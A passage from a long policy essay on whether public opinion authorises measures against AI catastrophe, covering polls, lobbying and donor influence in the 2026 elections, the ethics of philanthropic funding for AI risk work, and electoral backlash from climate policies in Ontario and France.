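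Support may become even more conditional when people judge a particular law. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany about the European Union's planned AI rules. People's support for legal requirements for AI depended strongly on whether they considered the planned rules adequate, and on their politics.

People's motives differ too. In the Fox News poll, 63% of voters said AI hurt privacy and 56% said it hurt job creation. Feiner describes concern in both parties about the effect of chatbots on children. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job. A legislature could respond to all these concerns with privacy rules, age checks and retraining without doing anything to prevent AI catastrophe.

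Still, people can authorise the same measure for different reasons. A pre-release test can check both whether a system leaks personal data and whether it would help someone build a weapon. Motives matter more when a measure serves only one of them. Limiting the size of AI systems does little for privacy, so wanting AI rules to protect privacy is no reason to support such a limit.

Fear of catastrophe is also among the public's motives. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. When asked to compare, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Misuse could also be catastrophic, for example if someone used AI to design a pandemic, so the 52% are not all thinking of smaller harms. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that most Americans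 worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But officials cannot infer from this concern which measure the public would accept.

### From a slowdown to a compute limit

The table sets four measures that could help prevent AI catastrophe beside the nearest result from the polls.

| Measure | Nearest poll result | What the question leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | 86% support independent safety standards, even if AI slows | What would make a system fail |
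| Licences for developers | 79% support a government test before use, for AI that makes decisions about people | Whether the government may stop a company from training a system at all |
| Limits on computing power | 64% think AI is developing too fast | Where to set the limit, who inspects, and what happens if other countries refuse |
| A halt | 68% support a bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence | How long the halt lasts and what would end it |

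Testing has the best claim to public authorisation. A halt also appears to have strong support, but that support falls when people are offered an alternative. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for the pace of AI development. 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. It seems that many of the 68% who back the pause bill would prefer a slowdown if offered one. Still, the public's preferred direction is clear, since 77% in Quinnipiac's poll wanted AI companies to stop or slow down.

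But a government needs a specific policy to slow a technology down. Specialists often discuss a compute limit, a cap on how much calculation a developer may use to train a single system. To enforce it, officials would have to know where the most powerful chips are and inspect data centres. They would also need agreements with other countries, because companies could otherwise train their systems abroad.

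The cap would also have to fall over time. Suppose that each year researchers find ways to build an equally capable system with a third of the computation needed the year before. To keep the same limit on capability, the government would have to divide the cap by 3 every year, making it 243 times lower after five years. A rule that first affected a handful of rich companies could then reach universities and small firms.

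Someone who approves of the first year's cap has not necessarily approved of the tighter one in the fifth year. Citizens would be authorising an agency to keep tightening the cap, with inspectors to enforce it, which is a much larger grant of power than "slow down" suggests. They might well agree to that, but the polls cannot show whether they would, because people can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without supporting any particular way of slowing it.

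### Why popular rules may not become law

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, examined 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in US policy between 1981 and 2002. When 80% of the public supported a change, the government made it within four years only about 43% of the time. Changes were more likely when affluent people and organised interest groups supported them. After accounting for this, Gilens and Page estimated that the views of people on middle incomes made almost no difference.

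Other political scientists have disputed that last conclusion. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time, only slightly more often than middle-income people. Omar Bashir (2015) pointed out that the original model explained little of the variation in outcomes and argued that it could understate the influence of ordinary citizens.

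The critics cast doubt on the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence, but they do not dispute how often popular changes fail, which is the more relevant finding for AI. The 43% figure is an average over many kinds of policy, so it does not predict what will happen to any particular AI law, but it shows that 80% support is far from a guarantee of adoption.

Part of the explanation may be that voters pay little attention to most laws. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Pepper Culpepper (2011) studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters followed the subject, and company managers usually got the rules they wanted. Politicians deferred to the managers' expertise, and managers often strongly influenced the working groups that drafted the rules and the press coverage of them. These advantages helped managers much less when an issue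 such as executive pay made voters angry, because politicians could then win votes by opposing business.

AI now involves both kinds of politics. Plans for a data centre can fill a town hall with protesters, but few voters will follow a dispute over which dangerous abilities a safety test should cover, or how many weeks outside testers should have with a new system. Many of the people who understand these questions best work for AI companies. If Culpepper is right, loud public demand for "guardrails" could produce a law whose details suit the companies it regulates.

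The comparison with takeovers is imperfect because AI companies do not all want the same thing. Ortutay and Sanders note that even some leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Low public attention can also help officials who want to act, since they can improve a testing procedure without winning a national campaign.

Whether legislators act on public support for AI rules also depends on what they expect voters to prioritise. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among Americans' three most important issues in the midterms, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. A legislator who expects an AI law to win no votes and to anger the companies that would pay for it can safely do nothing. Even if a legislature passes an AI law, a governor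 may veto it.

### What the midterms showed

The Democrats won the elections of 3 November 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. According to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues combined. CBS News's exit poll analysis (2026) attributed the result partly to economic frustration. Two weeks earlier, Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) had described priorities that voters in both parties shared, and its headline did not mention AI.

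CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and that large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans were also opposed, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

An issue can be a major factor in someone's thinking without changing their vote. The Democrats' lead among opponents of data centres does not show that the issue gained them support, because many of these people would have voted for them anyway. To measure the effect, a pollster would have to find people who switched parties, or voted instead of staying at home, because of data centres.

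Even a large effect would be weak evidence about public views on AI catastrophe, since people who oppose data centres mostly mention water, electricity and other local concerns. Tamilla Triantoro, who studies business analytics at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". The danger that AI might escape human control isn't tied to a particular place, so no candidate can promise to keep it out of one district.

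The elections therefore gave the Democrats no mandate to prevent AI catastrophe. They did not show that voters had rejected the idea either, because most voters had no chance to choose between different positions on AI. Brad Carson, a former congressman who campaigns for AI safeguards, told Feiner before the election that candidates did not differ clearly on the issue.

This could change if the parties divide. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. If one party campaigned for strict rules and the other against them, voters could give a mandate. But the campaign might also end the agreement between the parties that makes current polls striking, since people often adopt the position of the politicians they already support.

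### Delegating an issue that nobody ranks first

A better argument for a mandate starts from how people rely on others to manage most dangers. Hardly any Americans choose candidates based on aviation safety. Yet the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs, licenses pilots and can ground every plane of one type, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. It did not need to show that aviation was among voters' top issues. People pay little attention to aviation safety partly because they expect competent officials to deal with it.

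On this view, Americans have already said what they want done about AI. They want it to stay under human control and be checked by someone independent, and they want election campaigns to focus on prices.

The argument that broad support amounts to a mandate works well for testing, where support is high in both parties and lasted after people heard the objections. Distrust of politicians doesn't weaken the argument. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, but those people have a good reason to prefer the independent experts that 72% chose in Gallup's survey.

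Delegating to regulators is harder to justify for AI catastrophe than for risks like plane crashes, because voters cannot judge AI regulators by results. Careless aviation regulation eventually leads to crashes, but an AI regulator could seem competent for years and then fail to prevent a catastrophe. The legislature would have to supervise the AI regulator through published test results and outside reviews.

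Aviation regulators also have limited aims, grounding one model while the rest keep flying. The Federal Aviation Administration closed US airspace to civilian flights in September 2001, but for about two days and after an attack the whole country had seen. Support for routine inspection does not extend to a halt in AI development, which could last for years and would address a danger many people have never considered.

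Officials can reasonably treat this support as permission to require independent tests and keep systems that fail off the market. The tests could cover loss of control, since about eight in ten Americans call human control highly important. A long halt or a steadily falling compute limit would need much more explicit approval. Researchers could repeat the Maryland exercise with those measures to find out how close the public is to approving them. They would tell participants how long the restrictions might last, what they might cost and that China might not join.

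## Is it undemocratic for donors to fund AI risk work that the public does not put first?

Unlike officials, donors do not need the public's permission, because they are giving away their own money. They can fund research into AI takeover, or advertisements about it, however low voters rank the danger. Some political theorists think this freedom is a problem for democracy when the gifts are very large, and much of the money for AI risk work has come from a few very rich people.

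### The case against large gifts

Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford University, objects that big foundations have public power without answering to the public. Voters can remove a minister who wastes money, and customers can leave a bad company, but nobody can vote out a foundation. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, a reply to Reich, quotes him as saying that "Foundations are plutocratic", meaning that they give rich people power because of their wealth.

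Taxpayers help pay for donors' power. If a donor saves 35 cents in tax on each dollar given, a $100 million gift costs the donor $65 million and the treasury $35 million. Other citizens cover that $35 million through higher taxes, fewer services or more public debt, although they had no say in where the money went.

The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings focuses on how giving affects relationships. In University of Chicago Press' *Five Questions with Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), she argued that philanthropy can give the wealthy too much influence over public life and can make donors paternalistic towards the people they want to help. A charity that depends on one funder may drop the project its staff think best because the funder prefers another. The charity chose to take the grant, but it has lost some control over its own work. She thinks both problems can arise even when the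 donor means well and the gift does some good.

In *The Tyranny of Generosity and How we Can Tame it*, Lechterman (2022) is mainly concerned with which decisions belong to everyone. He argued that citizens must keep control of goods that free and equal citizenship depends on, such as basic education, poverty relief and police protection. A billionaire who paid for an excellent police force would still be deciding something that citizens should decide together. An essay in Law & Liberty objected that "Generosity cannot tyrannize", because tyrants, as Aristotle described them, pile up wealth for themselves and disregard the common interest. But Lechterman's complaint is that donors can have too much control even when they are generous.

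If AI risk specialists are right about the danger, protection from AI catastrophe is a lot like police protection. By Lechterman's standard, governments should provide it, and the more serious the danger is, the weaker donors' claim to run the response. Donors can still act while governments fail to. In an exchange of reviews with Saunders-Hastings, Lechterman said that private organisations standing in for a government take on some of its democratic duties, such as giving the people affected a say, and should treat the role as temporary.

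### Reich's defence of foundations

Reich also defends foundations because they can support causes that the majority does not care about and fund long experiments that companies and elected governments will not. A foundation can wait decades and survive many failures because it does not have to answer to customers or voters.

Early work on AI risk fits this defence well. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, began funding it in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT came out. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the grants seemed highly speculative at the time. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to people connected with a Stanford student initiative who wanted to run a summer programme. Few companies had a reason to pay for that then, and hardly any voters were asking for it. The programme, now called MATS, began with five fellows and now trains about 100 people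 at a time. It reports that over 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security.

The defence is weaker now that the field expects about $1.85 billion of philanthropic money in a year. An experiment should produce a result that someone else can judge. MATS' figures show that employers want its graduates, but not that the graduates have made a catastrophe less likely. Some of the work has passed to public bodies, since former MATS participants now staff government institutes as well as AI companies. This is roughly what Lechterman's idea of a temporary role for donors requires. If donors kept expanding their own programmes for decades, they would be making public safety policy privately and permanently.

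Funding AI risk work also makes society's mix of causes more varied, but the field itself relies heavily on one funder.

### A field with one main funder

Coefficient Giving's $351 million made up around 60% of estimated philanthropic spending on the field in 2025. Most of the organisation's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including a little over $200 million from other donors. If Good Ventures also funded about 80% of the AI grants, the couple supplied about half of the field's philanthropic funding (60% × 80%).

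This concentration matters even if every grant is sensible. A researcher whose proposal Coefficient Giving rejects has few other funders to approach, and may learn to propose whatever it tends to accept. In the letter, Alexander Berger, its chief executive, warned against fitting grantees into the funder's own plans, "almost like subcontractors", which is close to what Saunders-Hastings means by paternalism. He wants his staff to keep some of the humility of a funder that backs any good proposal, but also to take charge of big problems and help create new organisations. Taking charge in this way will make the field reflect their judgement more.

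Some of the money also depends on the success of AI companies. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reported that in 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, worth roughly $500 million, to his charity. He can no longer profit from those shares, but the charity can give away more if Anthropic does well. Many future donors will be in a similar position. Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy*, a machine-written page that deserves limited trust, mentions pledges by Anthropic's founders to donate 80%, which would make people who built the technology some of the largest funders of work on its dangers.

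### Paying for advisers in Washington

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It said this network was pushing policymakers to put an AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda, which could crowd out other worries and benefit the leading AI companies. Lazzaro (2023), writing for Fortune, called the influence covert. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute, which had received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

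Scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress for decades, because legislators need expertise that their own budgets don't cover. A dozen fellows is a small number beside the thousands of staff who work for Congress, although few of the staff knew much about AI in 2023. The reports show who paid the fellows, but not that any fellow took instructions from a donor or changed a particular decision.

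Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI while on leave from Georgetown University, told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Congress had passed a law to bring academics into government, and that Presidents Biden and Trump had both used it.

That answers the charge of divided loyalty, but donors can influence government without giving anyone orders. Suppose a congressional office wants an AI adviser and gets applications from 20 funded fellows who worry about AI takeover and two who worry about errors in welfare payments. Even if the office chooses freely and the adviser is completely loyal to it, the office is much more likely to hire someone who worries about takeover.

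### The money in the 2026 elections

By 2026 much larger sums were going into elections through super PACs, committees that can spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cited a count of $79 million spent by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. Most of it came from two rival networks.

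Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. NOTUS reported that OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the group $12.5 million in 2025. Together they supplied $50 million of the $50.3 million it raised that year.

Public First wants stronger AI safeguards. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million in two gifts. When Anthropic (2026) announced the second in July, it said Public First Action could not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also given $1 million of his own money to the Public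 First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

The restriction on Anthropic's gifts may limit election spending less than it seems to. Suppose a group has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. If a company then gives it $10 million for education only, the group can spend the $10 million it had planned for education on elections instead, doubling its election spending without using any of the company's money. The restriction is fully effective only if the group would not otherwise have paid for the education.

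The networks fought hardest over one Democratic primary in New York. Assemblymember Alex Bores had co-written the state's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) used election filings to calculate a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, out of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all the primaries. Either total comes to nearly $30 per resident of the district.

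Bores lost, although his side had nearly twice as much money from these networks. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a defeat for AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future spent its largest sum, $4.8 million, backing a Republican in South Carolina's Senate race, who also lost. Stan noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

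The spending can still do harm when it fails at the polls. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and observers he interviewed thought the groups had noticed how unpopular AI was. Money spent on a candidate who is sure to win can do little to change the result, but it can buy goodwill, and most voters have no way to compete for that.

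### How much power each kind of funding gives

AI risk donors fund very different things, and the democratic objections apply to some more than others. Saunders-Hastings wrote in her book that the case for democratic control is weaker when a decision has no significant effects on people who did not choose them. The table applies that idea to five uses of donor money.

| What the money pays for | What the donor can influence | Who can refuse or resist |
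|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Which questions scientists study | Researchers can decline grants, and others can test the results |
| Public education | Which dangers people hear about | The audience can ignore or dispute the message |
| Staff for government | Which experts officials rely on | The office can decline, but voters may never know |
| Lobbying | What a law requires | Legislators can refuse, but people must obey the law once it passes |
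| Elections | Who makes the law | Voters in that district can refuse, but the winner votes on laws for everyone |

A grant to study deception in AI systems imposes almost nothing on anybody, and citizens who consider the work pointless can carry on as before. It does exert some power, because it may draw talented people away from other subjects, and methods that make AI easier to control may also help companies sell it. But if such a grant is undemocratic, so is most private support for science.

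Public education is harder to judge because it can change the threat ranking itself. Anthropic described its gift as a way to draw more attention to the debate over AI policy. Public First Action also announced a $15 million campaign to win conservative support for safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Persuasion respects citizens more than going around them would, because it leaves the decision with them. Still, wealthy people can afford far more of it, and Lechterman worries that their preferences will shape which causes get a hearing. Donors who pay to raise public concern about AI also can't treat a later rise in the polls as spontaneous.

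Funding government staff gives a donor less obvious but potentially greater influence, since advisers help decide what officials read and whom they meet. This may be more troubling than ordinary lobbying, because legislators usually know whom a lobbyist represents. But unlike a lobbyist, a donor-funded fellow works for the office rather than for a client.

Lobbying and election spending are the hardest kinds of donor funding to defend, because they help decide which rules everyone must live under. The policy a donor lobbies for also matters. Lobbying for independent safety tests, which large majorities support, may bring the law closer to what the public wants. But a donor who lobbies for a limit on computing power that tightens every year is asking legislators to impose something voters have barely considered.

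One objection applies more strongly to research grants than to political spending, even though research grants give donors the least power over others. In the United States, donors can usually deduct gifts to research charities from their taxes, but not gifts to super PACs or to political nonprofits such as Public First Action. Taxpayers therefore subsidise the research grants, while people like Andreessen and Amodei pay for their political influence in full.

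It is not undemocratic for donors to fund research on a danger that most people rank low, but their funding becomes undemocratic to the extent that it helps a few people decide what everyone else must do, especially when voters can't see who is paying.

### Replies from the donors' side

Donors fund many causes that few voters would put first, including opera and the study of ancient languages. Lechterman himself thinks they should be able to, because citizens disagree about which public goods are worth having. He would let the government fund those with majority support and let minorities fund others. This argument is convincing for research and reasonable for public education, but it does not help much with lobbying, because a company cannot opt out of an AI law the way someone who dislikes opera can skip the opera.

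Housing reform shows how a minority cause can gain public authority. Berger recalls that in the early and mid-2010s many academics thought zoning rules were making homes too expensive, but almost nobody campaigned to change them. Open Philanthropy gave small grants to the first groups that did. The movement grew, and New York City and California have since changed their rules through the usual political process. Opponents had years to argue against the changes and can still campaign to reverse them. Donors who want AI rules could try the same approach, though specialists who expect an AI takeover within a few years will think it too slow.

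Supporters of AI safeguards also point out that the industry spends heavily to oppose such safeguards. Besides Leading the Future, there are three super PACs backed by Meta, listed in Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Companies also gain access to congressional staff. Sludge (2026), a news site that follows money in politics, reported that a group called Center Forward paid for House staffers to visit Seattle, San Francisco and Vancouver. At the headquarters of Salesforce, a software company, executives briefed staffers on how Congress should set limits on AI. Salesforce had given Center Forward $70,000 this year by the end of May.

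If one side has $100 million and the other has nothing, funding the side with nothing probably improves the debate. But this defence of donors is weaker than it was, because in the Bores race the side that wanted safeguards spent more, and its largest known corporate donor, Anthropic, is a leading AI company. Anthropic says it wants governments to be able to block models that could cause a catastrophe, presumably including its own. It could also benefit if strict rules were harder for smaller rivals to meet, so its money is a poor substitute for support from people with no stake in the industry. Even if both sides spent the same amount, the contest would be between two groups of rich donors, and their quarrel could drown out people worried about other effects of AI.

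The best reply is that giving the public a veto over donations would be worse. If donors could fund only what most people ranked high, groups that defend unpopular minorities would lose funding when they needed it most. A government could also use the veto against its critics. Lechterman agrees that charities and advocacy groups need money that the government does not control.

People can still criticise donors' choices without having the power to veto them. Saunders-Hastings described how Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, campaigned in the 1840s against the Free Church of Scotland for accepting slaveholders' donations. He used the controversy to build support for abolition without needing the power to ban gifts. Saunders-Hastings also pointed out that it would be odd to stop criticising politicians for fear that they might leave politics, though people make this argument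 about donors. AI risk donors should therefore expect public criticism of their choices and answer it. Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the field reflects an unusual set of values is a fair challenge to its funders, who remain free to reject it.

She also doubts that majority rule is always the right danger to worry about. In many democracies, powerful economic interests already block what majorities want. Where that happens, she thinks, philanthropy may not correct the majority's mistakes, because the majority was never in charge. Private money could help pass a popular AI safety law over industry opposition, but it could also become one more interest that legislators listen to before voters.

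### Reforms

The simplest reform is disclosure. Neither Public First Action nor Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, has to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's investigation, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and that a watchdog has alleged this broke federal disclosure rules. In February Weissman (2026) urged Congress to pass the DISCLOSE Act, which would make groups that spend on elections name their large donors.

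Disclosing funding would help people judge both warnings and reassurances about AI. In September, Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI's possible harms. The warnings may be true whoever pays for them, but readers are entitled to know who does. Without waiting for a law, funders could publish every grant that pays for a government adviser, and offices could announce which staff have outside funding. Berger, for example, discloses in a note to his letter that his wife now works at MATS.

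People who know where the money comes from still can't match it. To change that, Lechterman would give every citizen a voucher to pass to an organisation they choose, which would exchange it for cash. Groups seeking money for advocacy could accept only vouchers, and anyone who wanted to give more would have to buy extra ones at a rising price. Suppose each voucher is worth $50 to the organisation, and each extra one costs the donor $1 more than the one before, starting at $51. A donor who bought 1,000 of them would pay about $550,000 to deliver $50,000. Rich people could still give more than others, but influence would quickly become very expensive.

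Under such a scheme, AI risk groups would have struggled to pay for advocacy in 2015, when few people would have given them a voucher. They could still have done their research, because the limits would apply only to advocacy. Limiting only advocacy is sensible, but governments would have to decide whether a report on AI takeover counts as research or advocacy, and both sides would have a motive to mislabel their work.

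Other proposals would give the public some control over grants. The Boston Review reply to Reich suggested cutting the tax breaks for foundations and using the money for a public contest. Anyone could propose a project, and a jury or a lottery would award grants of $10 million or $50 million. Donors can also do this voluntarily. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let a panel of 50 residents decide how to give away €25 million of her fortune.

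Coefficient Giving's clearest change in AI risk work has been to bring in more donors, whose contributions more than doubled in 2025. This makes the field less dependent on one couple but gives the public no control. Saunders-Hastings makes the same point about giving circles, groups of middle-class donors who pool their money and choose causes together. She calls them "highly deliberative aristocratic" bodies because they still make decisions for people outside the group.

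A citizen panel would probably be bad at choosing between technical proposals, which need expert judgement. It could do better with public education and policy work, where the choice is largely about whose concerns get attention. A funder could have experts screen the proposals for quality, then have randomly chosen citizens hear from critics and decide which to support. If Coefficient Giving spends $1 billion on AI this year, 5% of that would give such panels $50 million, more than enough to find out whether they would back any work on AI catastrophe.

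## What happens when risk policy runs ahead of public priorities?

Officials who pass a law to reduce AI risk can face a backlash, in which voters punish them for it or the next government repeals it. But a fall in support for stricter rules isn't necessarily a backlash, because people may simply have got the rules they wanted.

### Wanting less after getting more

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared public opinion to a thermostat, which turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off once it is warm enough. When pollsters ask whether the government should do more about something, people compare what it does now with what they would like:

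demand for more policy = preferred level − current level

Suppose that on a scale from 0 (no AI rules) to 100 (a complete ban), the public wants a level of 60 and the current level is 20. Demand for more rules is then 40. A law that raises the level to 50 cuts demand to 10. The public doesn't want the law undone, but far fewer people will tell a pollster that the government should do more. If a second law raises the level to 75, demand falls to −15, and the public wants part of that law undone.

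Wlezien tested this on US surveys from 1977 to 1991 that asked whether the government spent too much or too little. He measured net support for more spending as the share who said "too little" minus the share who said "too much". Each 1% real increase in the money Congress approved for defence lowered net support by 2.7 percentage points, after he allowed for changes in how threatening the Soviet Union seemed. Other things equal, a 10% increase would therefore turn net support of +20 into −7. He had only 15 years of data, but the effect was nearly as large when he left out the two years with the biggest increases.

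The response was much weaker for social spending, at 0.18 points for each 1%. People mostly reacted to total social spending rather than to the budget for schools or health, probably because the news rarely covered individual budgets. In the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, Wlezien and Stuart Soroka argue that news coverage gives people a good idea of which way policy is heading, and that the whole public responds, not just its best-informed members.

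If people think about AI rules as they think about social spending, a law on deepfakes or children's chatbots could reduce demand for AI rules in general, including those meant to prevent catastrophe. Wlezien also found that people reacted to the money Congress approved and did not react separately to what agencies later spent. A well-publicised AI law might therefore satisfy voters even if it did little to reduce the danger.

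A fall in support for "more regulation" after an AI law would not show that the law had caused a backlash. Better evidence would be growing support for repeal, or votes lost by the politicians who passed it.

### Votes lost near wind turbines

In 2009 the Liberal government of Ontario, Canada, expanded its programme to replace coal power. It paid companies an attractive fixed price for wind energy and took away municipalities' power to refuse turbines. The premier, Dalton McGuinty, later said that local politicians would otherwise have kept sending developers elsewhere. In a 2010 poll, 90% of Ontarians supported wind energy in their region.

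Stokes (2015), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, measured how much support the Liberals lost because of the turbines. She compared changes in the Liberal vote in places with and without turbines, using 6,186 precincts, voting areas with an average of 350 voters. Communities could not refuse turbines, and developers chose the windiest sites, so politics probably had little influence on where turbines were built.

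The Liberals lost about 4–5 percentage points in precincts where a company had proposed a turbine and about 10 points where one was running. Stokes got similar results when she used wind strength to predict where turbines would go. The effect reached about 3 km from the turbines. Voters seem to have known who was responsible, since the same voters hardly punished the national Liberal Party, which had no say over the policy.

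Stokes estimated the total loss at 6,050 votes, in an election that left the government one seat short of a majority. That is an average of about 230 votes in each of the 26 districts she studied, so the party could have lost seats over the turbines only where the race was close. Even so, the government then stopped almost all new turbines, partly because a small group of voters was angry about a policy that nine in ten people supported.

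LSE's *Governments who push popular climate policies can be punished* (2015) notes that the government's losses in Ontario were larger where turbines already stood than where companies had only proposed them, although some politicians hope people will get used to a project once it is built.

### The French fuel tax

France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 at €7 per tonne of carbon dioxide. By 2018 the tax had reached €44.60, and the government planned to raise it to €86.20 by 2022. In November 2018, with fuel prices already high, protesters in yellow vests blocked roads across the country. They had other grievances, including the repeal of a wealth tax the year before, which probably made the carbon tax look more unfair. The government dropped the planned increases but kept the tax.

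A few months later, Douenne and Fabre asked over 3,000 French people about a carbon tax that should have been popular. It would add €0.11 to a litre of petrol and pay every adult €110 a year. A couple who did not heat their home with fossil fuels would gain unless they used more than 2,000 litres of petrol a year (€220 / €0.11).

| | Share |
|---|---|
| Households that would gain, by the researchers' estimate | 70% |
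| Respondents who expected their household to gain | 14% |
| Respondents who thought the tax would reduce pollution and fight climate change | 17% |
| Respondents who approved | 10% |

These beliefs affected support. Douenne and Fabre estimated that convincing people they would gain raised their likelihood of accepting the tax by 50 percentage points, and convincing them that it would reduce emissions raised it by 40 points. But few people were easy to convince. Their article, *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), reports that opponents tended to disregard good news about the tax.

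In surveys before and after the protests, about half of French people accepted an increase in the carbon tax. The 10% figure may therefore reflect anger at the time more than a settled opinion. It also suggests that a policy people resent can turn them against a fairer one that follows.

### Protection that lasted

Wind power has had the opposite effect in the United States. Many states passed laws requiring electricity companies to get part of their supply from renewable sources, which led companies to build more turbines. The Journal of Politics Blog's *Not in My Backyard* summarises a study which found that the turbines helped Democrats in congressional elections, with each additional 100 megawatts raising their vote share by about 1.7 percentage points. Members of Congress who had opposed renewable energy also voted against it less often as turbines went up in their districts.

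This is consistent with Stokes's results. She studied people living within a few kilometres of a turbine, whereas a congressional district is large enough to include many people who gain jobs or income from turbines but live out of sight of them. The neighbours may be angry in both countries, but they decide fewer elections when others nearby benefit.

Britain's Online Safety Act has lasted despite inconveniencing and irritating ordinary people. It makes websites check users' ages, and more than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it. The government kept the law and tightened it in 2026, helped by support for child safety in several parties. It is too early to say whether the Act will last for decades.

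The backlashes in Ontario and France had four things in common. People could see the burdens, such as turbines on the horizon or the price of fuel. The burdens seemed unfair, because they fell on rural residents and drivers while others gained. The main benefit, a more stable climate, was distant and shared with the whole world. And the people who bore the burdens had little say, most clearly in Ontario, where 78 municipalities passed resolutions against turbines but the resolutions had no legal effect.

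Two cases cannot show which of these four features mattered most. They are also well known because they went badly, and many policies with the same features may have caused no revolt. Still, Douenne and Fabre's experiment gives some direct evidence on two of the features, since people became much more willing to accept the tax when they believed that they would gain from it and that it would work.

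### Who would notice AI rules?

Some measures against AI catastrophe would cost a few companies money and hardly affect anyone else. Others would change what millions of people can buy or do.

| Measure | Who pays first | What ordinary people might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans and reports of accidents | Large developers | Almost nothing |
| Better security against theft of AI systems | Large developers | Almost nothing |
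| Independent tests before release | Large developers | New systems arrive somewhat later |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | Developers and their insurers | Higher prices or fewer free services |
| A ban on publishing powerful systems for anyone to download | Developers who publish them | Small firms and hobbyists lose free tools |
| A limit on computing power that tightens every year | Large developers | Slower progress, then limits on universities and small firms |
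| A long halt to AI development | Developers, chip makers and investors | Lost jobs and savings, and perhaps later medical treatments |

The first three measures are unlikely to cause a voter backlash, but the last two have most of the features that caused trouble in Ontario and France. Their benefit would also be harder to see than a cleaner power supply.

A tightening limit on computing power resembles the French tax in particular. The tax began at a level few people noticed, rose more than sixfold in four years, and met mass resistance when further increases were due. A limit that affected five companies at first could seem popular for years before it affected the people who would fight it.

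A measure that burdens only a few companies can face fierce opposition from industry even when a voter backlash is unlikely. Each company has a lot to lose and will pay people to fight the measure, while each voter gains too little to spend much time defending it.

### Who stopped California's bill?

California's SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to give the state their safety plans and be able to switch their models off (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The state could have held them liable for harm. The legislature passed the bill by large margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

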